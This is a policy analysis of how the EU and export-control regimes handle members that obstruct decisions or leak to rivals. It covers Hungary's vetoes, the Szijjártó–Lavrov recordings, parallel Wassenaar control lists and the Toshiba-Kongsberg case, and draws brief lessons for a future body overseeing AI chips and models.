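The legal writers Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp argue in *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Council misused Article 122. The treaties bar the EU from using its other powers to encroach on foreign policy, where governments kept their vetoes. If a measure could rest on more than one treaty article, the Court of Justice looks for its main purpose. They think this measure's main purpose was foreign policy because its wording is almost identical to that of the earlier sanction, the Commission's own guidelines class an asset freeze as a sanction, and the Commission proposed the measure as part of a plan to finance Ukraine.

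They accept that support for Ukraine was justified and that the other governments had no realistic alternative. But they warn that if an outvoted state persuaded the Court to annul the measure, the security behind the loan to Ukraine could disappear.

In a comment below the article, Bruno Immanuel Striebel objected that the Court has not yet interpreted the present version of the rule on encroachment, and that it has let the EU pursue foreign-policy aims through its other powers. Leichsenring answered that the EU can do this only where foreign policy is not the main aim. He added that earlier Article 122 measures in response to the war had time limits, while this one has only a review. The dispute therefore depends on the measure's main purpose, and the critics have the stronger argument on that point. The economic effects are real, but they depend on what Russia would do with the money,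 whereas the energy measures of 2022 dealt with shortages directly.

A bolder proposal had appeared six months earlier. In Verfassungsblog's *Overcoming the Hungarian Veto* (2025), Armin von Bogdandy and Luke Dimitrios Spieker argue that the Council could disregard a Hungarian vote against renewing the sanctions. A veto does not normally breach the members' duty of solidarity under the treaties, because the treaties provide for vetoes. But they think it does if a government casts it without a plausible reason, as part of a pattern of obstruction, during a war that threatens the EU itself. EU law treats an act as nonexistent if its defect is grave and obvious enough. The chair of the Council could therefore record that Hungary's vote was irrelevant, and the decision would pass, just as a unanimous decision can pass when a member abstains.

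A commenter writing as Novanglus replied that this would let a debatable reading of an abstract value override a clear treaty rule, and that judges could later use the same reasoning to settle policy on Israel or abortion. Spieker answered that the Council, a political body, would decide. Novanglus then asked who would review the legality of that decision. Another commenter, Sébastien Platon, asked why the willing states did not simply coordinate national sanctions outside EU law.

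In April 2026 the Court gave one part of the argument some support when it ruled, for the first time, that a member had breached the EU's founding values as such. The case was about Hungary's law on portrayals of homosexuality. But the Court limited such findings to manifest and particularly serious breaches, and the case concerned a national law, not a Council vote. The other governments never tried to disregard a Hungarian vote.

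### The loan backed by 24 states

After freezing the assets, the EU still had to decide how to finance Ukraine. The Commission preferred to lend Ukraine money backed by the frozen assets. Belgium was the main holdout. Most of the assets are held there by the clearing house Euroclear, and Belgium feared Russian retaliation and lawsuits, so it demanded unlimited guarantees from the other members. Italy, Bulgaria and Malta also preferred another solution. The leaders met Belgium's objection by changing the plan.

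On 18 December 2025, EU leaders agreed that the EU would instead borrow €90 billion on the financial markets. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia let the others go ahead in return for being exempt from the costs. The loan used enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets at least nine members act under EU law without the rest. The Commission proposes it, Parliament consents, and the Council authorises it, normally by qualified majority. Only the participating states then vote on the measure and are bound by it. The loan was only the fifth successful use of the procedure since 1999, according to Peters, Przetacznik and Maes (2026), in *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027*.

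Ukraine has to repay the loan only if Russia pays reparations. About €60 billion is for defence and €30 billion is for Ukraine's budget. Together they cover roughly two-thirds of its outside financing needs for the two years. The EU has to pay interest and other costs of about €1 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year after that.

*EU Foreign Policy via Enhanced Cooperation* (Bissinger, Kreilinger and Lewander, 2026) describes the arrangement as a framework that lets a large willing group proceed while preventing three members from obstructing it. Within weeks, Hungary showed that it could still obstruct part of it.

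### Why did Hungary still have a veto in February 2026?

The exemption spared Hungary the cost of the loan, but the guarantee came from the EU budget, which belongs to all 27 members. The Commission therefore had to propose three separate laws.

| Law | Treaty article | Agreement needed in the Council | Outcome in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the loan | 212 | Qualified majority | Council adopted it |
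| Adapting the EU's existing aid fund for Ukraine | 212 | Qualified majority | Council adopted it |
| Amending the EU's long-term budget | 312 | All 27 members | Hungary blocked it |

Article 212 covers financial cooperation with countries outside the EU, so the first two laws avoided the unanimity rule for foreign policy. The third let the EU use its budget to guarantee the loan and pay the interest, and without it the EU could not pay out any money. Some had proposed using the Russian assets through a separate company outside the EU treaties, which would have avoided the veto.

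Parliament approved all three laws on 11 February. On 23 February Hungary blocked the budget amendment, which it had agreed to in December, and a new package of sanctions against Russia. Breaking its December promise gave its critics grounds to call it a defector as well as a spoiler.

António Costa, who chairs the European Council, wrote to Orbán that leaders "are bound by their decision" once they reach a consensus. He accused Hungary of breaching sincere cooperation, the treaty duty of members to help each other carry out the EU's tasks. A month earlier, the Court of Justice had found Hungary in breach of that duty for voting against the EU's agreed position in a UN drugs body. That case concerned a vote outside the EU, on a subject where only the EU had the power to act, and didn't establish that a veto inside the Council can be illegal.

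Orbán vetoed the loan to Ukraine because of a dispute over oil. The Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian crude across Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia under an exemption from EU sanctions, had stopped operating after a drone attack in late January. In a letter quoted in *EU accuses Hungary of disloyalty for vetoing €90 billion loan to Ukraine* (Liboreiro, 2026), Orbán accused Ukraine of refusing to restart it for political reasons and called this "an unprovoked act of hostility". Ukraine blamed Russia for the damage, said repairs were under way despite continuing bombardment, and proposed supplying oil by sea instead.

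Most EU officials and ministers regarded the oil dispute as unrelated to the loan. Hungary did have a reason to link them, because the loan was for the country it accused of cutting off its fuel. But the timing also made the others suspicious, since Orbán was trailing by double digits before the April election. Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, said she didn't think it was a coincidence. Critics also pointed to allegations that Orbán's foreign minister had leaked information to Moscow, which the minister dismissed as an attempt to influence the election.

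### How the veto ended

Orbán lost the election on 12 April. The pipeline reopened on 22 April, and the next day the Council approved the budget amendment and the sanctions, according to Kyiv Post's *EU Approves €90B Ukraine Loan, New Russia Sanctions*. Magyar was not yet in office, so Orbán's outgoing government lifted the veto. The Council's decision came two months later than planned and made €45 billion available to Ukraine for 2026.

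The oil deliveries and Orbán's election defeat came too close together to separate their effects completely. The defeat removed any electoral reason for him to hold out. But the oil also met Hungary's public demand, and Slovakia, which had no election, lifted its block on the sanctions once the oil flowed, as it had said it would. Two months of criticism from the other governments had not changed Hungary's position, and they had no legal way to override its veto on the budget.

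### Should the EU end national vetoes?

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for using the moment to introduce majority voting in foreign policy, but two days after the election the idea had drawn little enthusiasm. Diplomats told The New Union Post that no government intended to give up its veto over the steps for admitting new members.

In September 2026 eleven states, including France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, made a more modest proposal. Their letter, described in *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes* (Nuttall, 2026), asked governments to abstain more often instead of blocking, respect the principle of sincere cooperation, give well-founded reasons for a veto, and not link foreign-policy decisions to unrelated issues. The last request would have applied to Hungary's veto in February, which Orbán openly tied to the pipeline with the slogan "no oil, no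 money". It would be harder to apply to a government that hides the link. Patrick Müller of the University of Vienna told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that Hungary usually presented its bargaining over frozen funds as foreign policy.

The letter also asked the EU to examine the passerelle clauses, which allow some decisions to move from unanimity to qualified majority without a new treaty. But all the governments have to agree to use one. The group of states formed in 2023 to promote majority voting in foreign policy also had 11 members by April 2024, according to SWP (2024), a German research institute, so support had hardly widened in more than two years.

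Supporters of reform point out that vetoes also weaken the decisions that do pass. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban is gone now the EU unanimity rule should go too* (2026) argues that governments have increasingly had to accept poor compromises on human rights to secure unanimity. It acknowledges that the EU has still agreed sanctions over abuses in many countries, including Belarus and Myanmar.

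The Dutch institute Clingendael questions whether abolishing the veto would make the EU stronger, because vetoes protect members' vital interests. It notes that the Netherlands often uses its own. Smaller states have traditionally seen unanimity as protection against the largest members. In February 2026 Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, called for an overhaul of the voting rules to stop governments from exploiting unanimity. Seven months later, Lithuania did not sign the letter, and neither did Estonia or Latvia.

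## What can a group do about a member that serves a rival?

A group can overrule a member by majority vote, but that member still hears the discussion. In March and April 2026, journalists published evidence that Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, had told his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, what EU governments were saying in private. It is the best-documented recent case of a member accused of serving a rival. The other governments never announced a formal restriction on Hungary, and the problem eased only when Hungarian voters removed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán.

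### What is on the recordings?

The Washington Post published the first report on 21 March, relying on unnamed officials. Ten days later a group of investigative outlets, including VSquare, Delfi Estonia and The Insider, began releasing recordings and transcripts of calls from 2023 to 2025. *Kremlin Hotline* (Cieśla, Gielewska and colleagues, 2026) reports what the two ministers said.

On 14 December 2023, at the summit on Ukraine's membership talks, Szijjártó left the room during a break, called Lavrov, and told him how the negotiations were going and what Hungary planned to do. Lavrov replied that "sometimes good-willed direct blackmailing is the best option". Hungary still gave way, and Orbán took a prearranged coffee break during the vote so that the membership talks could go ahead.

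On 30 August 2024, Lavrov called Szijjártó on behalf of Alisher Usmanov, a Russian billionaire under EU sanctions. He reminded Szijjártó of a promise to help Usmanov's sister, Gulbahor Ismailova, who was also under sanctions. Szijjártó answered that Hungary and Slovakia would propose removing her from the list the following week. The EU removed her seven months later, after the two countries threatened to block renewal of the sanctions.

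In the same call, Szijjártó told Lavrov about an argument at the previous day's meeting of EU foreign ministers. Lithuania's minister, Gabrielius Landsbergis, had said that customers such as Hungary and Slovakia were helping to pay for Russian missiles, and Szijjártó recounted his own reply. Landsbergis confirmed to the journalists that the argument took place, which is good evidence that the recording is genuine.

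Another call was probably less serious than it sounds. In July 2024 Lavrov asked for the text of a compromise on minority rights in Ukraine's membership talks, and Szijjártó offered to send it through the Hungarian embassy in Moscow. A senior EU official told Cieśla and colleagues that the text was almost certainly the negotiating framework, which was already public. A Western intelligence official suggested that Lavrov might have been testing how far Szijjártó would go.

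The most damaging call may be one with Russia's deputy energy minister, Pavel Sorokin, in June 2025. The EU was preparing a new package of sanctions, and Szijjártó said he had already got 72 of 128 entities off the list. He then asked Sorokin's staff to help him identify how the measures would hurt Hungary, because that would give him more room to object. In public he had said Hungary was blocking the package over EU plans to phase out Russian energy.

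### What did officials allege, and how did Szijjártó answer?

The Post's sources said that Szijjártó regularly briefed Lavrov during breaks in meetings, and one said that "every single EU meeting for years has basically had Moscow behind the table". The published calls are too few to establish this. They include one from a break in a summit and several in which he discussed closed meetings or negotiations afterwards.

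Officials who read the transcripts also interpreted them differently. A European intelligence officer thought they read like a case officer handling an agent, while a senior EU diplomat thought Szijjártó was "just being a useful idiot".

Szijjártó first dismissed the Post's report as "fake news", but his answer changed as the evidence came out. At an election rally on 24 March, he confirmed that he spoke to Lavrov "before and after" Council meetings, as he did to the American, Turkish, Israeli and Serbian ministers. European Pravda's *Hungary's Szijjártó confirms he calls Russia's Lavrov during closed-door EU meetings* (2026) quotes him explaining that EU decisions on energy, the car industry and security affect Hungary's relations with countries outside the bloc. He denied breaching any security rules and said ministers discuss no secrets at that level.

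Once the recordings appeared, he did not deny their contents. He blamed foreign secret services for trying to influence the election and defended his contacts as sovereign diplomacy that Hungary needed for its energy supply. He made the December 2023 call during the summit, which fits poorly with "before and after".

His point about secrets is stronger, because none of the published calls clearly involves a classified paper. But the EU treats ministers' discussions as confidential whether or not the papers are classified. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, told him in late March that the Council's internal deliberations "must not be disclosed to third parties", according to European Pravda's *EU says it urged Hungary's Szijjártó not to disclose confidential discussions* (2026).

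### Was Hungary a Russian proxy?

Hungary had its own reasons to do much of what Russia wanted. It bought large amounts of Russian oil and gas, so it would have opposed a ban on them without prompting from Moscow. Kinga Redłowska, a sanctions expert at the London think tank RUSI, told Cieśla and colleagues that a state may legitimately withhold consent on such grounds. She added that the vetoes also served Orbán's domestic campaign against Ukraine and gave him leverage over EU funds.

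Self-interest explains other episodes less well. Szijjártó tried to protect 2Rivers, a Dubai company that traded Russian oil and moved it by tanker, although Hungary has no coast and gets its oil by pipeline. It is also unclear what Hungary gained from taking Usmanov's sister off the list. Russia's foreign minister had requested her removal, and the other governments did not know about the request.

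Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, answered that removing a name from the sanctions list takes the agreement of all 27 members, so a critic would have to call all of them Russian agents. But at each six-monthly renewal, either Hungary or Slovakia could let the sanctions on about 2,700 people and entities lapse, so the other members gave up a few names to keep the rest. An EU diplomat said that the two countries usually opened with a long list of names and settled for two or three.

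Some evidence also suggests that Moscow did not direct Hungarian policy. Orbán let the membership talks go ahead on the day that Lavrov recommended blackmail, and Hungary eventually accepted the July 2025 sanctions with 2Rivers still on the list. The recordings are strong evidence that a minister did Russia specific favours and passed on what his colleagues had said in confidence, but weaker evidence about the government as a whole.

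An open opponent is easier to deal with, because the other members can see the veto, ask what it wants and decide whether to agree. With a suspected proxy, they have to establish what is happening, and the proof usually comes from intelligence that its holders cannot share without exposing the source. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, wrote that his side had been suspicious "for a long time". Journalists made the evidence public three weeks before an election, which helped Szijjártó present it as foreign meddling.

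Orbán also shifted the argument to how the evidence was obtained. He asked his justice minister to investigate eavesdropping on a member of the government, although the Post had not reported any wiretap, according to CP24's *EU 'concerned' by reports Hungary leaked information to Russia*. The Guardian's *Hungary charges journalist after claims minister was in touch with Moscow* (2026) reported that Hungary charged Szabolcs Panyi, one of the journalists behind *Kremlin Hotline*, the same week.

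Contact with a rival is weak evidence that a member serves it, because talking to outsiders is part of a foreign minister's job. Groups also sometimes benefit from having a member that the other side will talk to. Szijjártó told Lavrov that he had offered to carry messages to Moscow for Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau. What the member says on the calls is better evidence. Szijjártó was arguably entitled to share Hungary's own plan for the December summit, but he had no right to share Landsbergis's remarks from a closed meeting.

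### Did the EU cut off Hungary's access?

No EU institution announced a formal restriction. *EU calls on Hungary to clarify 'concerning' reports of Russia leaks* (Zsiros, 2026) reports that the Commission declined to say whether it had stopped sending Hungary sensitive documents, and that the Council said it was assessing whether Szijjártó had broken any rules. Politico reported that the EU was limiting the flow of confidential material and that leaders were meeting in smaller groups. In Cieśla and colleagues' *"Sinister" and "Unacceptable"* (2026), Commission sources described an informal "diplomatic quarantine".

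Landsbergis, by then out of office, wanted to ban Hungary from all official EU and NATO meetings. Diplomats told the Kyiv Independent (*Suspected leaks to Moscow rattle EU*) that this was impossible, because only formal meetings can take decisions and those always include all 27 EU members. Hungary attends even when a majority vote is enough to decide. Governments could prepare their positions in regional or like-minded groups, as they had long done, but they then had to bring the results to formal meetings with Hungary present.

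Governments also protected themselves by saying less. Tusk wrote that he spoke in meetings "only when strictly necessary", and several diplomats said they held back too. This requires no vote or proof, but ministers find it harder to reach a compromise when they keep their real concerns to themselves, and loyal members hear as little as the suspected one.

A narrower restriction seems to have worked. Szijjártó complained to Sorokin that the EU would not show him its papers on 2Rivers because it could identify no Hungarian interest in the company. This test let the EU withhold the papers without accusing him of anything, and the company went on the sanctions list. The same test would not have kept him out of a discussion about energy, where Hungary had an obvious stake.

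Symbolic penalties did not stop Hungary from passing information to Russia. After Orbán visited Moscow in July 2024, Josep Borrell, Kallas's predecessor, moved a ministers' meeting from Budapest to Brussels. Member states were divided over attending in Budapest, and Szijjártó signalled that he would come to Brussels anyway, according to ABC News' *The EU is putting new pressure on Hungary's Orban over his outreach*. The ministers met in Brussels on 29 August, and Szijjártó described their discussion to Lavrov the next day.

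Taking sensitive work away from a difficult member has limits, as NATO's dealings with Hungary show. In 2024 the allies let Hungary stay out of a new mission coordinating aid and training for Ukraine. Hungary contributed no staff or money, and in return it did not block the other 31 members. But it kept its delegation at NATO, and in March 2026 European Pravda reported a NATO source's concern that the delegation could endanger classified military planning. Moving that planning to a coalition outside NATO would have kept it away from the delegation, but the coalition would have had to work without NATO's staff and procedures.

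### Criminal law and a change of government

Hungary already had a law that made it a crime to spy on the EU's main institutions for a country outside the EU. Its parliament passed the law after Béla Kovács, a Hungarian member of the European Parliament, was exposed as a Russian spy. Legal experts thought the law might cover Szijjártó's conduct, and Péter Magyar, then leader of the opposition, called that conduct treason. But a government will rarely prosecute its own foreign minister for carrying out its policy.

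The EU therefore waited. Liboreiro (2026), in *'Alarming': Von der Leyen to raise Hungary's 'Russia leaks' with EU leaders*, reported that Brussels officials kept a low profile to avoid giving Orbán material for his campaign. After the second set of recordings, the Commission spoke of "the alarming possibility" that a member government was coordinating with Russia. Waiting gave a suspect time to destroy evidence. Zsiros (2026), in *Péter Magyar accuses outgoing foreign minister of destroying confidential documents*, reported that Magyar, citing sources inside the foreign ministry, accused Szijjártó the day after the election of shredding confidential papers about sanctions. The ministry had not responded when the report appeared, and Magyar did not take office for almost four more weeks.

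On 16 July Magyar announced an official investigation into Szijjártó's ties to Russia. He gave no details because the case involves classified files, but promised to publish what the law allows after the initial findings, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Hungary opens investigation into former FM Szijjarto's Russia ties*. Secrecy still limits what the public can learn, even though the government now has a strong reason to expose its predecessor.

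Szijjártó had announced the day before that he was leaving parliament for an executive job at BYD, the Chinese carmaker. AP's *Hungary probes deal with China's BYD carmaker after ex-foreign minister takes job* reported that the government had opened a separate inquiry into a BYD investment he had negotiated. Neither inquiry has shown that he broke the law.

A change of government did more than any remedy the EU had, but the EU could not control when it happened. The recorded calls go back to 2023, more than two years before the election. A group could wait indefinitely if the member it suspects of acting for a rival holds no competitive elections.

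### Why a leak can do more harm than a veto

The Hungarian leaks mostly concerned political bargaining. A body that policed AI chips or models would hold more dangerous information. A cheat would learn from inspection findings which sites the inspectors watch and what they have missed. A register of chip locations would help a thief or a saboteur, and an enemy could use it to choose targets in a war. Results from safety tests could reveal which protections on a model fail, and how. Even advance notice of a new export rule would give buyers time to stockpile chips or arrange to divert them through third countries.

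A coalition could often recover from a veto. Hungary's block on the Ukraine loan was public from the first day and delayed it by two months. A leak is harder to recover from, because nobody can take back the file and the members may go on relying on a secret that their rival already has.

No voting rule reduces the risk that a member will pass information to a rival, and a larger membership increases it. If each member independently had a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one member doing so would be about 23% in a group of five and 88% in a group of 42. Members that might leak are probably easier to spot than this assumes, but the calculation supports keeping raw data with a few people and giving most members only the conclusions.

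Restricting who can see sensitive evidence makes accusations harder to settle. If inspectors report that a state has hidden a data centre, and only a few governments may see the images, the accused state will say the evidence was invented and the other members will have to choose whom to believe. Members may also resent a restriction aimed at them, so it is easier to agree on who sees what before anyone is under suspicion.

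Suspicion of a leak can do damage even if no one ever proves one. If developers and governments think a rival reads the files, they will report fewer missing chips and failed safety tests, much as Tusk stopped speaking freely in Brussels. The body would then lose the information it exists to collect.

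## How have export-control groups worked around a member they cannot expel?

Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement gives it less power than Hungary had over the EU's loan to Ukraine. Hungary could delay the loan for two months because the EU could not pay out the money until all 27 governments agreed. Wassenaar's lists have no legal force until each member writes them into its own law, so a government can control exports of a new technology without Russia's agreement. Since 2024, more than 30 states have done this for quantum computers, advanced chips or the equipment that makes them.

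### How do the four regimes work?

Wassenaar is one of four export-control regimes, informal groups of supplier states that coordinate their export controls. Thirty-three states founded it in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the committee through which Western states had kept military technology from the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar's members aim to prevent build-ups of arms that could destabilise any region, rather than to counter a known adversary as COCOM did. Its lists include dual-use technology, which is civilian technology that also has military uses.

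Members propose changes to the lists each year, and their experts review them. A plenary, which normally meets in Vienna in December, then adopts changes and admits new states by consensus. According to NTI, members must run strict national export controls and act in line with agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Brockmann explains in *The multilateral export control regimes* that the other three regimes also decide by consensus and that none of the four has legally binding lists.

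| Regime | Founded | Covers | Members (end of 2022) | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | 48 | Inside | Inside |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Goods useful for chemical and biological weapons | 43 | Outside | Outside |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction | 35 | Inside | Outside |
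| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 | Inside | Outside |

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Australia Group, which Russia never joined, condemned the invasion. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, which both include Russia, could not agree on any public statement after their plenaries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which also includes Russia, published its usual report only because the chair issues it without needing consensus.

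The missile regime had a further problem because Russia held its rotating chair at the time of the invasion. Most other members stopped working with the chair, who still made an official visit to Belarus a week after the invasion and later visited countries including Vietnam, Mexico and Pakistan. Technical talks continued, and Switzerland took over the chair at the October plenary, so the yearly rotation limited the damage.

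The Australia Group's smoother year is only rough evidence of how much Russia's absence helps. Nearly every state has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so the group's members have less to disagree about than states that sell each other chips.

### What has Russia blocked?

Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI wrote in 2026 that since 2022 Russia has vetoed new list items in all three regimes it belongs to. Several major proposals failed at Wassenaar. Members later imposed their own controls on technologies they had discussed there, including quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

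Some of the delay has causes other than Russia. CSIS estimates that adding a technology can take up to three years, partly because the plenary meets only once a year. At the end of 2022, Brockmann expected the proposals on quantum technology and additive manufacturing to need more time regardless of relations between Russia and the West. Membership had also stopped growing before the invasion. India was the last state to join, in 2017, and applications from others are still pending.

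The Wassenaar Arrangement still agrees on less contentious items. In 2022 it added certain submarine motors and technology for supersonic flight to its control lists. According to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer matter militarily. None of the changes named in the statement concerns chips or quantum computers. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea in the chair, and no results had come out by 5 December.

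The Russian government has some basis for fearing that the group might act against it. When the United States, the EU and others restricted trade with Russia in 2022, they used the regimes' lists to help decide which goods to withhold. Any new entry Russia accepts could become one more item it cannot buy, so it has a reason to refuse even controls it considers sensible.

### How did the other members get round the veto?

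American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024, and governments soon began to act separately, using their ordinary powers over exports, which did not require Wassenaar's approval. On 2 February, France put export controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. Britain followed in March and Canada in June, and Italy, Spain and Australia updated their lists over the summer.

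On 6 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, linked these national lists. It required a licence to export certain quantum, chipmaking and additive manufacturing items anywhere, but created Licence Exception IEC for countries with equivalent controls. For example, an American maker of a listed quantum component would need a licence to sell it to Brazil, but not to Japan if Japan controlled the same component. CSIS counted 24 technologies under the exception. Nine of the 11 eligible countries were in Europe, and the other two were Japan and Australia. Not every country qualified for every technology.

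The Netherlands expanded its controls on chipmaking equipment the next day, and Japan extended its list the day after that. The timing was deliberate, since the Federal Register (2024) rule describes the controls as the product of extensive discussions with international partners.

The EU had a harder legal problem. Its dual-use regulation allows the Commission to update the common list only to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of the export-control regimes. Until 2025, the Commission did this by copying the regimes' decisions. The European Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024), for example, followed what the four regimes had agreed the year before. Russia's veto in Vienna therefore also kept items off the EU's common list.

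The member states found a way round this in the wording of the regulation. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). In the accompanying memorandum, the Commission argued that its powers extend to commitments that the members have made but the group has not yet added to its list. It also blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes the regimes had adopted in 2024.

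The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025. It covers quantum computers and additive manufacturing machines as well as the chipmaking and computing items. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, and the list took effect on 15 November.

This is a generous reading of the regulation, because a promise that states make without the group's agreement is not obviously a commitment they accept as members. Cyprus does not even belong to Wassenaar. The approach also relied on all 27 EU states accepting the commitments. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary did accept them, but a refusal would probably have undermined the argument that the member states had done so.

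The EU used the same method again in September 2026, when it updated its control list with both the regimes' decisions and additional commitments by member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update added more computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks that print the finest chip patterns. It took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). In July the Commission had asked to keep its power to amend the list for another five years. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) treats the extra Wassenaar commitments as an ordinary use of that power.

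### Why does this work without a new treaty?

When Wassenaar adopts an item, its members agree on a common text and make a political commitment to apply it through their national laws. If enough governments write the same text into their laws without a Wassenaar decision, exporters in those countries face much the same rules as if the group had adopted it.

Members had already proposed and debated the items at Wassenaar, so those who wanted to go ahead had common text to work from. Common codes also make the lists easier to compare. The EU puts the extra items in a "500 series", and Britain planned similar entries from 16 December 2025, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

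The US exception partly replaces the promise with an incentive. Like the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol, it reserves a benefit for participants, in this case trade with American suppliers without individual licences. A state qualifies by changing its own law, and the United States decides whether the resulting controls are equivalent. No group votes on admission.

It is unclear how much the incentive achieved. Six of the governments in CSIS's timeline had changed their lists before the exception existed, and the first countries to qualify were already close American partners, so the exception may have mainly rewarded countries that would have cooperated anyway.

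By the end of 2025, at least 32 of Wassenaar's 42 members controlled some of these technologies. They were the 26 EU states that belong to the group, plus the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and Norway. The other ten include Russia, India, South Korea, Switzerland and Türkiye, and some may have similar controls.

### Would expelling Russia or starting again be better?

Russia would have to consent to its own expulsion. CSIS adds that an attempt to expel it could alienate other members, so that the group lost several members instead of one. The group would then include fewer suppliers.

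The willing states could instead leave and found a new regime with a different voting rule. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime, while the German engineering association VDMA wanted members to apply the proposals discussed at Wassenaar despite any Russian veto, which is close to what members did. Many states' laws depend on the Wassenaar lists, and European governments worried that a new group would look like an alliance against China. Bromley and Maletta note that proposals for alternative arrangements have gained little support.

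Parallel lists avoid both problems because they leave Wassenaar in place. The group is still useful for negotiating technical details and for setting standards that outsiders copy. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), who heads the group's secretariat, calls its lists a public good open to any country and counts 45 non-members with which it holds regular discussions. Singapore, Israel and Taiwan apply similar controls without being members. The EU's method also depends on Wassenaar's survival, because the EU's legal argument rests on what states have accepted as members of such groups.

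Parallel lists were therefore the best available way to get controls adopted, but they don't affect admissions, which Russia can still veto.

### What do parallel lists lose?

National control lists do not match, at least for a time. Goods move freely inside the EU, so a company could buy an item in a state that controlled it, ship it to one that did not, and export it from there. For some of the technologies that France restricted in February 2024, this was possible until the EU list took effect 21 months later. More than half of the member states had additional national controls in 2025, according to WorldECR. Some still had them in July 2026, when the Commission published a new compilation of national lists, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Other member states may require licences for items on those lists, but they don't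 have to.

Members of the regimes also tell each other when they refuse a licence, so that a buyer turned away by one supplier cannot simply go to another. This exchange does not cover items outside the common list unless governments arrange a substitute. Sharing those refusals through Wassenaar's own channels would also let Russia see which buyers had raised suspicion.

Workarounds also damage the regimes' reputation. The regimes' controls apply to all destinations, which helped to win over states such as India and Mexico that had once suspected them of withholding technology. A list that Western allies adopt on their own looks more like COCOM. Brockmann argues that critics who call the regimes outdated often conflate preventing dangerous build-ups of arms with staying ahead of a rival. If a chip control serves mainly to keep China behind, Wassenaar's failure to adopt it is weak evidence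 that the group is broken.

Bromley and Maletta suggest reviewing China's stalled applications to join Wassenaar and two of the other regimes, though they admit this would be very hard at present. Membership might draw China closer to common standards, but because the regimes decide by consensus, it would also give a veto to the government that chip controls affect most.

CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 have weak oversight. Most of those 150 cannot make advanced chips, but goods can pass through them. WorldECR reports that Western components still reach Russian weapons through intermediaries in places such as Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. It also lists Türkiye, a Wassenaar member, as a route, so even a regime without a Russian veto would have goods diverted through intermediaries.

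Parallel lists are also easy to undo. A government can drop an entry from its own list unilaterally, whereas removing an item from Wassenaar's list takes consensus, so any member can block it. The United States can also withdraw its exception unilaterally. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments, and the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China.

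## What happens when an ally breaks the common controls or will not match them?

Parallel export lists work only if each government enforces its list as strictly as its partners enforce theirs. In the 1980s Japan and Norway failed to stop two companies from selling the Soviet Union machines for making quiet submarine propellers. The Netherlands now refuses to adopt some of the limits that the United States wants on chipmaking machines for China. In both cases American legislators aimed their penalties at companies, because they had no practical way to punish an allied government.

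### COCOM had rules but no penalties

COCOM, the Cold War export-control committee, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. By the 1980s its members were Japan and most of the NATO countries. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement without a binding treaty. The members kept common lists of embargoed goods, and every member had to consent before one of them sold the more sensitive goods to a communist state. But each government decided for itself whether to bring a sale before the committee, and the committee could not punish a government that didn't.

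In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then agreed because the Soviet Union could get similar presses from France. COCOM turned the sale down because France had sold its presses without asking COCOM and never admitted it, so Cyril Bath lost the order even though it had followed the rules.

The Battle Act of 1951 denied American aid to any country that allowed strategic exports to embargoed communist states. But until the Toshiba case, according to Wrubel, the United States overlooked its allies' evasions because it feared that pressure would destroy COCOM.

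### What did Toshiba and Kongsberg sell?

The American spy John Walker had revealed to Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation looked for machines that could cut smoother propellers, and a small Japanese trading firm put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four milling machines for $17.4 million, each able to shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controllers and software.

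COCOM banned exports to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machines with nine, which used controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that the machines had two axes and would go to an electricity company in Leningrad, but they went to a shipyard. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were for simpler equipment. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines disguised as drilling equipment.

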